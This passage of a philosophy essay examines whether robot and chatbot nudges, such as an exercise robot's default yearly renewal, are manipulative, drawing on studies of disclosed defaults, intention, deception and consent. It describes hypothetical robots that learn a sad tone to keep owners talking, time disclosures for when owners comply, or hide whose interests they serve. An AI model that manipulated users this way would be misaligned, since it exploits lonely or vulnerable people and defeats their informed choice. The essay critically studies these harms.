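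Saghai's first condition implies that people can easily resist only what they are able to notice. De Marco and Douglas (2023) disagree in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. In their example, a chief executive wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and secretly has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and buys that. He easily resists the nudge without knowing that anyone arranged the shelves to influence him.

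De Marco and Douglas add Liliana to answer a possible objection, that Jacob had nothing to resist because he felt no temptation. Liliana is tempted, reminds herself of her diet and moves on, as unaware of the scheme as Jacob. An owner who always pays by the month and says "just one month, please" is in Jacob's position. These examples convincingly show that a nudge can be easy to resist and still be hidden, so Saghai's test can't serve as a test for openness.

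### Whether the nudge is open to view

De Marco and Douglas identify four things people mean when they call a nudge transparent. The yearly renewal is more transparent in some of these senses than in others.

| Meaning of "transparent" | The robot's yearly renewal |
|---|---|
| The nudger could defend the policy in public | Perhaps: the company might tell a journalist that knees need a year of exercise |
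| The nudger discloses it | No, if the robot says only "I'll renew your plan" |
| A watchful person could easily notice it | Perhaps, if the robot's app shows when the plan ends |
| The person does notice it | Only some owners will |

Thaler and Sunstein rely on the first meaning. Their "publicity principle", borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, forbids a government to adopt policies that it couldn't or wouldn't defend openly to its citizens. This may restrain officials who fear a scandal, but it gives the person being nudged no information.

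Disclosure can also cover different facts. De Marco and Douglas separate the fact that an option is the default, the effect this has on people, and the fact that somebody arranged it to have that effect. When the nudger sells something, it helps to add whose interests the arrangement serves. The robot could disclose any of the following:

- That there is a nudge: "I'll renew for a year unless you ask for a month."
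- How it works: "People usually keep whichever plan I suggest."
- Whom it serves: "The company earns more from the yearly plan."

The owner learns from the first sentence that there is a choice. The second is a reason to think carefully before agreeing, and the third is a reason not to treat the default as impartial advice. A robot could be frank about the first two and still mislead an owner who assumes it suggested a year because that would help the knee.

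### What happens when people know about a default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges of this kind "typically work best in the dark". If that were true, a company would have to choose between honesty and effectiveness. *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a much weightier decision than a subscription. Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average, were asked to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say.

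The form came with answers already ticked, favouring prolonging life for half the participants and comfort for the others. Some participants learned about these defaults before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed the form again with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes.

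| | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, after learning that the first had defaults | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The default still affected people's choices when they knew about it. But with or without a warning, it had no effect on their answers to a more general question about the goal of their care. About 80 per cent chose comfort over a longer life whichever answer the researchers had ticked in advance, presumably because they had firm views.

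Loewenstein and colleagues think the warning may have weakened the default, but their data can't show whether it did. The paper gives totals of both 758 and 1,027 participants, while its percentages fit four groups of only 104 to 133 people. The 17-point and 10-point gaps differ by seven points, but with groups of that size the margin of error on that difference is at least about eight points, so the warning may have removed much of the default's effect or none of it.

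The warning also didn't mention that people tend to keep defaults. It only explained what a default is and that another group had received the opposite one. *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) tested fuller disclosure in a laboratory experiment on paying to reduce carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of this information significantly changed its effect. The researchers also didn't find that reactance affected how people responded to the information.

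More recent work suggests that openness may make nudges more effective. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that transparent nudges changed behaviour more than covert ones. This finding is fragile, because a 2023 version of the analysis by Maniadis and others found no difference. In that version, defaults were over-represented and only two of the studies took place in the field. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, raises methodological objections to the usual conclusion that transparency leaves a nudge's results unchanged.

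A University of Pennsylvania centre for research on social norms describes a review of 87 tests in which transparency made nudges more effective in 38 per cent of cases and had no effect in 60 per cent. Explaining how the nudge works was the only kind of disclosure that seemed to have a significant positive effect.

A default can still work when people are told about it. An honest company can therefore disclose its defaults and still benefit from them, but disclosure may give people little protection. De Marco and Douglas describe an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default and tells them that the aim is to help them save. Employees may take this as credible advice and find it harder to opt out than if the employer had said nothing. A robot that openly explains its default could sell more yearly plans for the same reason.

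Neither Loewenstein's team nor the 2018 experiment tested a default that earned money for whoever set it. Defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them, so "the company earns more from the yearly plan" is probably the disclosure most likely to weaken the nudge, and the one a company has most reason to leave out.

### Whether the default serves the owner's own aims

David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, said in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that policymakers could use disclosed nudges without ethical concerns, but only if the default is actually best for the individual. Thaler and Sunstein's version of this condition is based on what people themselves would judge best. That is safer, because a company can easily persuade itself that a year of exercise is good for everyone.

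One could apply the test to the yearly plan by checking how long the people who get it keep exercising. If most are still exercising in the tenth month, the default probably serves their aims, even though the company also profits, but it doesn't if most stop after six weeks. The answer may differ between owners, and suggesting the same plan to everybody is harder to justify for a robot that has data on how a particular knee is healing than for a paper form.

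A nudge can fail this test without being manipulative. Saghai mentions a policy that gives American Medicare patients generic drugs unless they ask for the brand name. Its main purpose is to contain costs, but it need not be underhanded. An influence can also pass the test and still be manipulative, as when the nurse flirted for the patient's own good. The test is better at identifying who has a complaint about the outcome than at identifying manipulation.

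### Whether the default gives a reason

A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog contrasts two ways of getting a friend to save for retirement. You could show her what compound interest would do to her savings, which gives her reasons to save, or you could change the default on her form, which seems to bypass her thinking altogether.

The philosopher Neil Levy denies that this contrast is as sharp as it looks. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that well-designed nudges do give people reasons, although people may not consciously recognise them. A default often works as an implicit recommendation, and it is rational to be guided by recommendations. Levy discusses an experiment in which 54 per cent of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient. When a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference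 to bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs.

Many people accept defaults more readily when they are tired or busy. Levy argues that this is reasonable, even though it looks like laziness, because someone who is temporarily less able to judge for themselves has good reason to rely more on other people's judgement.

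Loewenstein's experiment is a problem for this view. Participants who received the warning knew that another group's forms had the opposite answers ticked, so the ticks couldn't reasonably count as advice. The ticks still shifted answers by about ten points. The simpler explanation is that part of a default's influence has nothing to do with recommendations, though some people may have skimmed the warning. Levy is probably right about the rest of the influence, since defaults that look like recommendations tend to have larger effects.

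Even where Levy is right, the robot's nudge can still be manipulative. Levy compares bad nudges to lies, which also work through people's reasoning and undermine their autonomy by giving them bad reasons. If the owner hears "I'll renew for a year" as a judgement about the knee, but the company chose a year for the revenue, the robot has given false evidence without saying anything false. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes a related danger. A designer can expect people to reason well while being nudged, and use that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends.

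Giving a reason therefore distinguishes honest defaults from manipulative ones only if the reason is good and the company believes it. By that standard, a one-year default is acceptable if the company set it on a physiotherapist's advice and the robot states it aloud. If the robot doesn't state it, the default fails the standard even if the advice was sound, because an owner who doesn't know that the plan lasts a year can't take its length as a recommendation.

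### Transparency when the nudger is a robot

A form gives everyone the same explanation, but a robot can recognise the person in front of it and decide how much to explain. Calboli raises two problems with this.

The first question is whether users should be able to choose how open the robot is with them. Calboli imagines an obese person who relies on a robot to lose weight, and whose life may depend on it. The person believes any transparency would ruin the effect and asks the robot to keep its nudges completely and irrevocably secret. Calboli compares this request to John Stuart Mill's problem of people who want to sell themselves into slavery, and leaves open whether designers should allow it.

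Much of the difficulty comes from the word "irrevocably". Asking a robot to nudge you secretly towards a goal you have chosen is like asking a friend to hide the biscuits. You know that there will be nudges and what they are for, though you won't recognise each one. It is hard to see who wrongs you if you can call the arrangement off, but if you can't, the robot may keep steering you after you have changed your mind. The secrecy may also be unnecessary, since the experiments on disclosed defaults give little reason to think that telling you about a nudge would stop it working. A well-designed robot would tell you that before agreeing.

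Other users might want the robot to explain everything. Calboli suspects that so much explanation could turn the relationship into a series of annoying exchanges and make the nudges less effective, but notes that nobody has tested this.

The second problem is whether a robot should collect data to find out which mixture of nudging and transparency works best on a particular person. It might learn, for example, what time of day to make a suggestion and when to explain it. Such data could help people achieve their goals, and the robot could advise them how to rearrange their own surroundings. Calboli worries that people who feel watched may react against the robot and start to avoid it.

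That objection applies only to monitoring that people notice. Discreet monitoring raises a more serious one, because the robot would choose its explanations by whether they get people to comply. Suppose it has learned that an owner always says yes on Sunday evenings, and it mentions the company's profit only then. The disclosure is true, but the robot has picked the moment when it will make no difference. This is very close to the indifference to people's reasons that Klenk regards as the mark of manipulation. Requiring the robot to give the same facts before every renewal would prevent this, though it would involve some repetition.

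### Feeling manipulated

Another, perhaps simpler, approach is to ask people whether they feel manipulated. Rüger, Janssen and colleagues did roughly this at the Technische Universität Dresden in June 2025, in *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*. They asked 110 students to imagine buying a hoodie for €59.99 from an online shop where a chatbot handled the checkout. Each student saw a screenshot of the chatbot offering a choice between standard and more sustainable delivery. For 47 of them, the sustainable option was already selected. The other 63 read that 76 per cent of customers had chosen it, a nudge known as social proof.

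| Average rating on a six-point scale | Default | Social proof | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of choosing standard delivery | 4.48 | 3.66 | 0.012 |
| "I felt as if the chatbot had guided my decision" | 3.06 | 3.89 | 0.006 |

Students who saw the social-proof message were less inclined towards standard delivery and felt more strongly that the chatbot had guided them. The result is surprising because Rüger and colleagues had cited earlier research in which people expected a default, but not social proof, to threaten their autonomy.

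The comparison isn't quite fair to the default nudge. The students saw a picture of a default but weren't subject to one, because they had to rate how likely they were to choose each kind of delivery and couldn't just do nothing. The experiment also had no group that saw a neutral chatbot, so it can't show whether either nudge changed anyone's preference.

Rüger and colleagues conclude that social proof worked partly because it made people feel manipulated. By their figures, this feeling accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.82-point difference in delivery ratings, or just under a quarter. But the influence could run the other way. Students who had decided to follow the majority may have said the chatbot guided them because it had in fact influenced their decision.

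The students rated a statement about guidance, which isn't the same as manipulation. A person who asks a pharmacist which painkiller to buy should feel guided. Even a question that used the word "manipulated" would measure how the students felt rather than whether they were manipulated. The message gives customers a fact they can weigh or ignore if the shop's figure of 76 per cent is true, but it is a lie if the shop invented the figure. The students would have seen the same screenshot in either case, and presumably felt the same.

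The feeling also depends on noticing the influence. A sentence about other customers is an obvious attempt to persuade, while a preselected box is easy to overlook. Most of Sabour's participants, for example, found the shopping assistants with hidden aims helpful. A high rating for feeling guided may therefore mean that a nudge is easy to notice, which is a point in its favour on most accounts of manipulation. Such ratings help predict whether customers will resent a chatbot or stop trusting it. But a company that used them to check its robot for manipulation could improve its score by hiding the nudges better.

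## Whether it matters that the nudger is a robot

When the exercise robot says "I will be sad if you stop", the company that wrote the sentence is to blame under most accounts of manipulation. But a human physiotherapist who said the same thing would mean something by it and might really be sad. The robot can seem incapable of manipulation or worse than a human manipulator, depending on which of these differences one emphasises.

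### Manipulation without intentions

The argument that robots can't manipulate people is short:

1. To manipulate someone, one must intend to influence them.
2. Robots have no intentions.
3. So robots can't manipulate anyone.

Even if this is right, it doesn't help the company. A forged letter has no intentions either, but the forger can use it to manipulate whoever reads it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing to an AI system the intentions of its designers, of its user, or of the product or service it belongs to. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher recommends always asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac question", after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for a better-looking man to send. The question is easy to answer when the company wrote the robot's words, but harder when no person wrote them.

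The claim that robots have no intentions is also ambiguous. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) draws on the philosopher John Searle to distinguish intrinsic from derived intentionality, or "aboutness". A shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, whereas a person's wish for milk is about milk however anyone else interprets it. If manipulation requires intrinsic intentionality, robots probably can't manipulate.

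Engineers use a less demanding concept of intention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a proposal that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A robot would have an intention in this sense if it predicted how long each of several sentences would keep its owner talking and picked the one that would do so longest, but not if it just played a recording.

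*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour would improve its results. This is often true of systems that can influence people easily, because their results usually depend on what people do. But an incentive doesn't imply an intention, just as a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has an incentive to operate needlessly but may never do so.

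The other way to resist the argument is to deny that manipulation requires an intention to influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, without mentioning intentions. Klenk's view that manipulators are indifferent to people's reasons also seems to suit machines, since a robot that picks sentences by their effect never considers whether they reveal any reasons. But a thermostat doesn't consider anyone's reasons either, and it isn't manipulative. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk is unsure whether a machine's inability to care makes it manipulative or means that the concept doesn't apply to it.

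Klenk therefore focuses on the person affected and argues that people can be manipulated without a manipulator. On this account, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago had been a cyborg, the same thing would have been wrong with Othello's belief about his wife. This captures the victim's complaint well, but it counts too much as manipulation. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also acts because of an injustice, yet the robber has coerced, not manipulated, them. Klenk even counts people as manipulated when low bridges keep them from a public beach, which looks more like exclusion.

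Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a further problem for the view that manipulation doesn't require intention. A man called Daniel encounters someone who makes him suddenly want to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

One difference between Daniel's case and manipulation by a machine is why the influence is there. The other person's behavior makes Daniel want a drink, but that isn't why they behave that way. If software tries out many sentences and keeps those that sell the most renewals, the robot does use a sentence because of its effect on people. This kind of selection can serve much of the same function as a human manipulator's intention.

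This test also explains why some harmful influence by robots isn't manipulation. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams describe a robot that hears the order "break her phone" and asks, "Should I break Shauna's phone or Leah's phone?" The robot asks only to resolve the ambiguity and might refuse to break either phone. But in their experiments, people found the wrongful action more acceptable after reading or watching exchanges like this one. No person or software had chosen the question for that effect, so the effect was accidental, though designers should still prevent it.

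Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, draws a different conclusion about the algorithms that select posts and advertisements on social media. Standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing in these cases, so Graff thinks we need another concept to explain what is wrong. The owner would then need a word other than "manipulation" for the complaint, but the complaint would be no weaker.

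### A robot that learns to sound sad

Suppose the company programs the exercise robot with the single goal of making conversations last longer. When owners say goodbye, the robot tries different tones of voice at random and records how long they stay. On average, they stay another minute after a cheerful goodbye and four minutes after a sad one. The software gradually uses the sad tone more often, and after a few thousand goodbyes it rarely uses any other. If it keeps separate records for each owner, it will sound saddest with the people who find it hardest to leave. Many of them may be lonely, although nothing in the software represents loneliness.

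The robot sounds sad because sounding sad makes people stay, though nobody at the company wrote a sad line or wanted owners to feel guilty. By the selection test, it is manipulating its owners before anyone at the company knows.

It isn't plausible to blame the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, discuss an experiment in which robots evolved signals that deceived other robots, but they point out that people had designed the evolutionary process and chosen its goal. According to *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, moral responsibility requires an agent that can endorse, revise and answer for its actions. The robot revises its behaviour when the averages change, but it couldn't justify the sad tone to its owner.

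Blaming the owners would be unfair too. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that people have much choice about treating machines as if they were alive, especially machines that seem to need care.

That leaves the company, whose responsibility depends on what it could foresee and what it later learned. Sharkey and Sharkey borrow the phrase "foreseen but not intended" from Andreas Matthias, who used it for the deception when a machine says "I love you". A company that rewards long conversations should expect its software to find ways to make leaving unpleasant. It could have restricted the tones or rewarded something else, such as how far the knee bends. *Manipulation and the AI Act* compares this approach to the law of negligence, in which foreseeable harm matters even if nobody intended it.

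Once the robots are in use, the company also has their records. If it discovers that sad goodbyes produce the extra minutes and keeps the goodbyes, it has chosen them just as much as if it had written them. Never looking at the records wouldn't excuse the company, because it knows that the software is experimenting on its customers.

A robot may still use tactics that no reasonable company would have predicted. Klenk accepts that nobody may be to blame in such cases, but holds that we are still responsible for preventing technology from manipulating people in future. If the robot's maker bought the language model from another firm, that responsibility should fall on whoever can change the objective or remove the tone, which may be both firms.

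### Whether displayed feelings deceive people

The sad tone might also be objectionable because it is false:

1. A robot that sounds sad conveys that it feels sad.
2. The robot feels nothing.
3. Conveying something false to people deceives them.
4. So the robot's emotional appeals deceive people.

Danaher distinguishes three things that a robot could deceive someone about:

- **External states** are facts about the world. The robot might tell an owner that a healthy knee is still weak.
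- **Superficial states** are feelings or abilities that the robot appears to have but lacks, such as sadness.
- **Hidden states** are abilities that the robot has but conceals. It might turn its eyes away while another camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks that lying about the knee is as wrong for a robot as for a person and raises no special problem. More controversially, Danaher thinks that a robot's displays of feeling usually aren't deceptive. We can't observe other people's feelings directly, so we rely on their behaviour. If a robot consistently behaved like a sad companion, we would have the same kind of evidence that it was sad, and Danaher doesn't think that the lack of a biological brain should override it. On this view, which Danaher calls "ethical behaviourism", behaviour is the best evidence of sadness, though sadness may be more than behaviour.

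The exercise robot fails Danaher's own test, which requires behaviour to be consistent and reasonably complete. A companion that sounds sad when its owner cancels a subscription, but never when its owner is in pain, isn't behaving like a friend. The theory also has a problem, because behaviour is weaker evidence of a feeling when we know that something else explains it, as with an actor who weeps on stage. We can likewise explain why the robot sounds sad without supposing that it feels sad.

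Sharkey and Sharkey take the opposite view, that a robot deceives people if its appearance or behaviour leads them to believe it cares about them, whether or not anyone intended this. Their examples are the viceroy butterfly, which birds avoid because it looks like the inedible monarch, and people with dementia who believe a toy doll is a real baby and are willing to give up their own beds for it. These examples aren't equally convincing. The butterfly's markings evolved because they fool birds, and the learned sad tone resembles them in this way, whereas the doll's effect seems to be an accident.

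Sharkey and Sharkey argue that whether deception is wrong depends on whether it harms individuals or society. They accept that Paro, a furry robot seal, can improve the well-being of vulnerable people, but they worry that people may neglect human company, buy things they don't need, or trust robots with decisions that robots can't make competently. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) raise the last of these concerns against Danaher. A robot that seems more capable than it is may lead people to trust it too much, so superficial states can matter even when no feelings are involved.

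Most adults know that a robot isn't sad, so its sad tone probably doesn't deceive them. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions of talking machines to stage magic, where the audience helps to create the illusion and needn't believe in it. Sharkey and Sharkey think this comparison fits people who know something about robots, but not small children or people with cognitive impairments.

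However, knowing that the robot feels nothing may not stop the tone from working. Danaher reports an argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel that humanlike signals trigger emotional reactions directly, without any false belief. They use it to defend such robots, because it implies that the robots don't deceive anyone. But it also implies that a well-informed owner is no better protected than a naive one. People cry at films even though they know that nobody has died, but a robot, unlike a film, could ask them to renew a subscription while they are upset.

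An owner who knows that the robot has no feelings may still be wrong about why it sounds sad. If the company chose the tone because it keeps people talking, and hides this, it is hiding a real fact about the robot. This is close to what Danaher calls hidden state deception, which he considers the most serious kind. When a companion robot deceives its owner this way, he calls it betrayal, because friends and relatives owe each other a loyalty that shops don't owe their customers. Companies that sell robots as companions shouldn't be able to avoid this duty by pointing out that the companion is a machine.

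The duty of loyalty doesn't depend on friendship with a robot, an idea many people will reject. Danaher notes that lawyers owe loyalty to their clients because of their professional role. A company that encourages people to rely on its robot for advice about their knees could have a similar duty not to exploit that reliance.

### Whether people can consent to a robot's influence

The company may answer that the owner agreed to all this when setting up the robot. A critic could reply as follows:

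1. A robot may influence people in ways that might harm them only if they have given informed consent.
2. Informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to decide freely.
3. People can't properly understand social robots, and they can't help responding to them socially.
4. So social robots may not influence people in ways that might harm them.

Berzuk and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, provide much of the support for this argument but don't go as far as its conclusion. They want designers to narrow the gap between what robots seem to be and what they are, and to protect people's freedom to decide. They write from a Canadian perspective, but much of their legal material comes from Britain and the United States.

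| Area of law | What it requires | Where social robots may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties intend to be bound and understand the essence of the agreement | People may misjudge what the robot can do, and the robot may not understand their requests |
| Identity in contracts | People know whom they are dealing with, which courts presume when they meet in person | Meeting a robot in person reveals little about its abilities |
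| Negligence | Businesses that create risks take steps to protect people, as bars must do for drunk customers | Companies can profit from friendly behaviour that lowers people's guard |
| Informed consent in medicine and research | People receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily | The technology is hard to explain, and its social signals may still affect people who understand it |

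Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment to show that knowledge may not be enough. A robot urged people to continue a tedious task, and almost half obeyed even though they knew they could stop at any time. Some explained that they saw no point in arguing because they thought robots couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so seeing the robot as a mere machine was part of the reason they gave in.

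The requirement to understand does not call for technical knowledge. Patients can consent to a drug without knowing any pharmacology, and an owner can easily understand the sentence "The robot tries different tones of voice and keeps those that make you talk longer." A robot that keeps learning creates a harder problem, because the company can't disclose a tactic that the robot hasn't found yet, and the owner's earlier consent may not cover it.

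Even if people can't help responding socially to robots, it doesn't follow that they can't consent to what a robot suggests. People can't help responding to a human smile either, but we don't conclude that they can't consent to buy something from a smiling shop assistant. To make the argument work, the critic would have to show that robots interfere with people's decisions more than other people do.

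Influence also probably doesn't require informed consent in general. Doctors and researchers need it because they expose people to risks that laypeople can't easily judge. A robot that directs someone's recovery from surgery poses similar risks, but one that suggests coffee doesn't. Where people can't protect themselves by giving or withholding consent, the law can impose duties on the other party. For example, bars must look after drunk customers even though the customers chose to drink. If owners can't meaningfully consent to the sad tone, the company should stop using it, but this isn't an objection to the robot's honest advice.

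### Robots, shop displays and salespeople

A display of chocolate beside a till influences customers without using any information about them. A salesperson can watch customers and adjust to them, but only a few at a time. Customers can also get away from a salesperson by going home, whereas the exercise robot is in the user's home.

It matters that the nudger is a robot because a robot can wait until its owner is likely to agree. To get away from it, the owner would have to switch it off and lose the exercises too.

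Robots can also collect far more information than salespeople. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that reads tiny facial movements with high-speed cameras while it searches the customer's social media posts. A company could build such a robot, but the example doesn't show that it would sell more. They cite a more modest result, in which passers-by spent nearly 30 per cent longer helping a robot when it used a script adapted to their cultural background. A perceptive human could also have adapted the script.

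Adaptation can do harm without looking like a sales technique. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that therapy robots may favour activities patients already find comfortable and avoid difficult ones they need. The exercise robot could keep its subscribers by giving them pleasant sessions that don't relieve their stiff knees. A physiotherapist might be tempted to do the same, but would have a professional reputation to protect and might feel ashamed.

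This difference matters especially once people become attached. In 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika stopped it from having erotic conversations. Berzuk and colleagues report that users were so upset that the company posted suicide prevention information, and it later restored the feature for existing users. People can therefore become strongly attached to a machine that, like Replika, has no physical body. People also become attached to their hairdressers, but a hairdresser can grow fond of a customer in return and may stop pushing an expensive treatment when the customer looks worried. A robot will stop pushing only if its designers make it do so.

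On the other hand, designers can make every robot accept a single refusal, whereas a sales manager can't guarantee that all staff will. A robot also doesn't depend on commission for its living. Because it lacks human feelings, it is free of some restraints and some temptations, and the company decides what replaces them.

Scale changes the company's incentives. Suppose one owner in a hundred renews only because of a particular sentence. A salesperson with 200 customers gains two renewals from it, while a company with a million robots gains 10,000. The sentence does no greater wrong to each person, but the company has much more reason to look for it. Scale can also make abuse easier to detect, since an inspector can test one robot instead of following thousands of salespeople, though this helps less if each robot learns different behavior in its own household.

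None of this shows that a robot's words are more persuasive than a human's. Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which people complied more with physical robots than with characters on a screen, but that research didn't compare robots with salespeople. In the line-judging experiment, adults gave in to humans but not to robots. The stronger reason for treating robots differently is that one company can control an adviser that people live with and may come to trust, and that records what they do. A salesperson rarely has all these advantages over a customer.

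### Children and dependent adults

Courts can set aside contracts that children make with adults, and changes that elderly people make to their wills under undue influence. The usual reason is that these people may be less able to understand an agreement or resist pressure. There is evidence that children have trouble resisting robots too, as they often repeated robots' wrong answers. Children also tell robots secrets that they would keep from adults, according to Berzuk and colleagues, and may not realise that the robot can pass them on.

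Dependence is a separate reason for protection. An adult who dislikes the exercise robot can return it, but a care-home resident may have no say. If the robot is also the resident's main company, refusing its requests may seem risky even to someone who understands the robot perfectly. Sharkey and Sharkey fear that relatives will believe the robot is meeting the person's need for company and visit less often, which would increase the dependence.

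Somebody else usually consents for these users. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with a NAO robot. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than in his classroom and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. Parents who want this help for their child may have to accept the manufacturer's terms or go without. They can read an explanation of the robot, but the robot influences the child, and the treatment is intended to change the child's behaviour.

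Distracting toddlers may be acceptable because they can't yet follow reasons, but people who can't follow reasons are also the least able to notice when an influence serves someone else. A robot that sings to get a child to brush their teeth may be harmless, while one that sings to get the child to ask for a new toy exploits the same weakness. For these users, it is important that someone independent of the manufacturer checks what the robot's nudges are meant to achieve.

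Some people defend even outright deception of patients with dementia. An article in Technology and Society discusses whether people have a right that robots not lie to them. Kant's ethics forbids lying, but someone who judges actions by their consequences might approve of a robot that deceives such a patient for the patient's own good. That defence doesn't cover deceiving the patient for the manufacturer's benefit.

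Sharkey and Sharkey would prohibit sensitive uses, such as robots that care for babies or frail older people, unless the manufacturer can show that they are beneficial. They compare this to the testing of medicines. They acknowledge that the harms they fear are partly speculative. Their evidence on infants comes from neglected children in Romanian orphanages and baby monkeys raised with artificial mothers, so it shows the effects of severe deprivation rather than of an hour a day with a robot. They also say it would be unethical to test those effects by leaving babies with robots for long periods. Where such tests are unethical, a ban that lasts until there is good evidence could be permanent. That seems acceptable for robot nannies, but it would be a real loss if it kept a useful therapy from older children.

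Zarkos (2026), in *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, warns against treating every attachment as harmful. Young people can feel close to a chatbot without depending on it, and protecting them from all closeness would be paternalistic. Zarkos reviewed the research, found no study that established long-term harm to minors, and therefore argues for testing safeguards instead of assuming that they work. The more serious concern is design that makes it hard to stop, such as the sad goodbye.

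Age and diagnosis also don't fully determine who needs protection. Berzuk and colleagues cite Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo's argument that vulnerability changes with circumstances and that designers can deliberately create it. A healthy adult who has just been bereaved may be easier to influence than a confident twelve-year-old. Rules that protect only children and people with dementia would not cover that adult, even though a robot that records who finds it hard to say goodbye would detect the vulnerability.

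## Robots designed to make people more generous or just

Borenstein and Arkin described companion robots that would nudge people to become "more socially just". Such a robot could, for example, use the tone of the exercise robot's sad goodbye to get its owner to give to famine relief. The exercise robot's goodbye earned money for its manufacturer, but nobody could object that the company was profiting from the donation.

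### Rawls's principles in the playroom

A designer who wants a robot to make people more just needs a standard of justice. Borenstein and Arkin use the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that free and equal people would accept two principles:

- Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others.
- Inequalities of wealth or authority are just only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the worst-off members of society.

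Under the principle about inequality, surgeons may earn more than cleaners if the higher pay encourages people to become surgeons and so leaves even the poorest better off.

Borenstein and Arkin's main example is children's play. They cite research suggesting that children develop a dislike of inequality between the ages of three and eight, but tend to favour their own group. A robot could smile when a child shares toys, look disappointed when the child refuses, and encourage the child to play with less familiar children. With adults, it could look for free time in the owner's diary and suggest helping with a literacy campaign, or check that an emergency appeal is genuine and then recommend responding to it. It could also tap a parent who is working while a child sits alone in front of the television.

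Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, such as its laws and tax system, and they don't settle how many toys a four-year-old should share. In *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, Klincewicz (2019) objects that many ethical theories favour sharing and openness to outsiders, and that Borenstein and Arkin don't explain what makes these attitudes Rawlsian. Borenstein and Arkin had said that they used Rawls only as an example and that designers could use another theory. But the choice of theory would matter if the robot had to recommend one cause over another. Rawls's concern for the worst off would favour the literacy campaign over an appeal for the local opera house, and another theory might not.

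### How much control the owner keeps

Borenstein and Arkin describe three designs that differ in how much control owners have over the nudging. Whether owners know about the nudging is a partly separate question.

| Design | When the robot nudges | What the owner can do | Whether the owner knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt in | Only after the owner chooses it | Leave it off or turn it off again | Yes, at least in general |
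| Opt out | From the start | Turn it off | Only if someone explains it or the owner notices |
| No way out | From the start | Ignore the nudges or stop using the robot | Only if someone explains it or the owner notices |

The opt-in design respects the owner's choice best, but mostly people who already want to be more generous will turn it on. The opt-out design would reach more people because many never change a default, so Borenstein and Arkin think society might benefit more from it. They also cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's worry that people may feel controlled by a technology they should be using to control their surroundings.

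Borenstein and Arkin compare the no-way-out design to speed limiters in cars and to phones whose owners can't stop the police from tracking them. The argument for it would be that justice in society matters more than individual autonomy. However, a speed limiter stops people from endangering others, which the law already forbids, whereas spending a free evening at home is legal. The design also removes an advantage they claim robots have over drugs that might improve people's morals: an owner can shut a robot off. If the nudging can't be switched off separately, the owner can escape it only by giving up everything else the robot does.

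Knowing about a nudge doesn't give people control over it, just as a driver can know about a speed limiter without being able to control it. An owner who has opted in may also not realise that the robot's crossed arms are one of the nudges they agreed to.

### From justice to empathy

In *Nudging for Good* (2017), Borenstein and Arkin discuss robots that encourage empathy, by which they mean seeing the world from another person's perspective and sharing that person's emotions. They hope that more empathy will lead to more giving. Their robot might have "sad eyes" when its owner declines to donate and look happy when the owner gives. It might suggest a heart charity to an owner with a family history of heart disease. It would also ask at a "vulnerable moment", if it could detect one, because the owner would then be more likely to donate.

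Borenstein and Arkin acknowledge that people also give out of guilt or for a tax break, so donations are a poor measure of empathy. A robot that learned from donations alone might learn to induce guilt because it works best, without making its owner more empathetic. They expect that robots will, for now, be better at changing people's moods than their characters, which might be enough to raise money but wouldn't make anyone more just.

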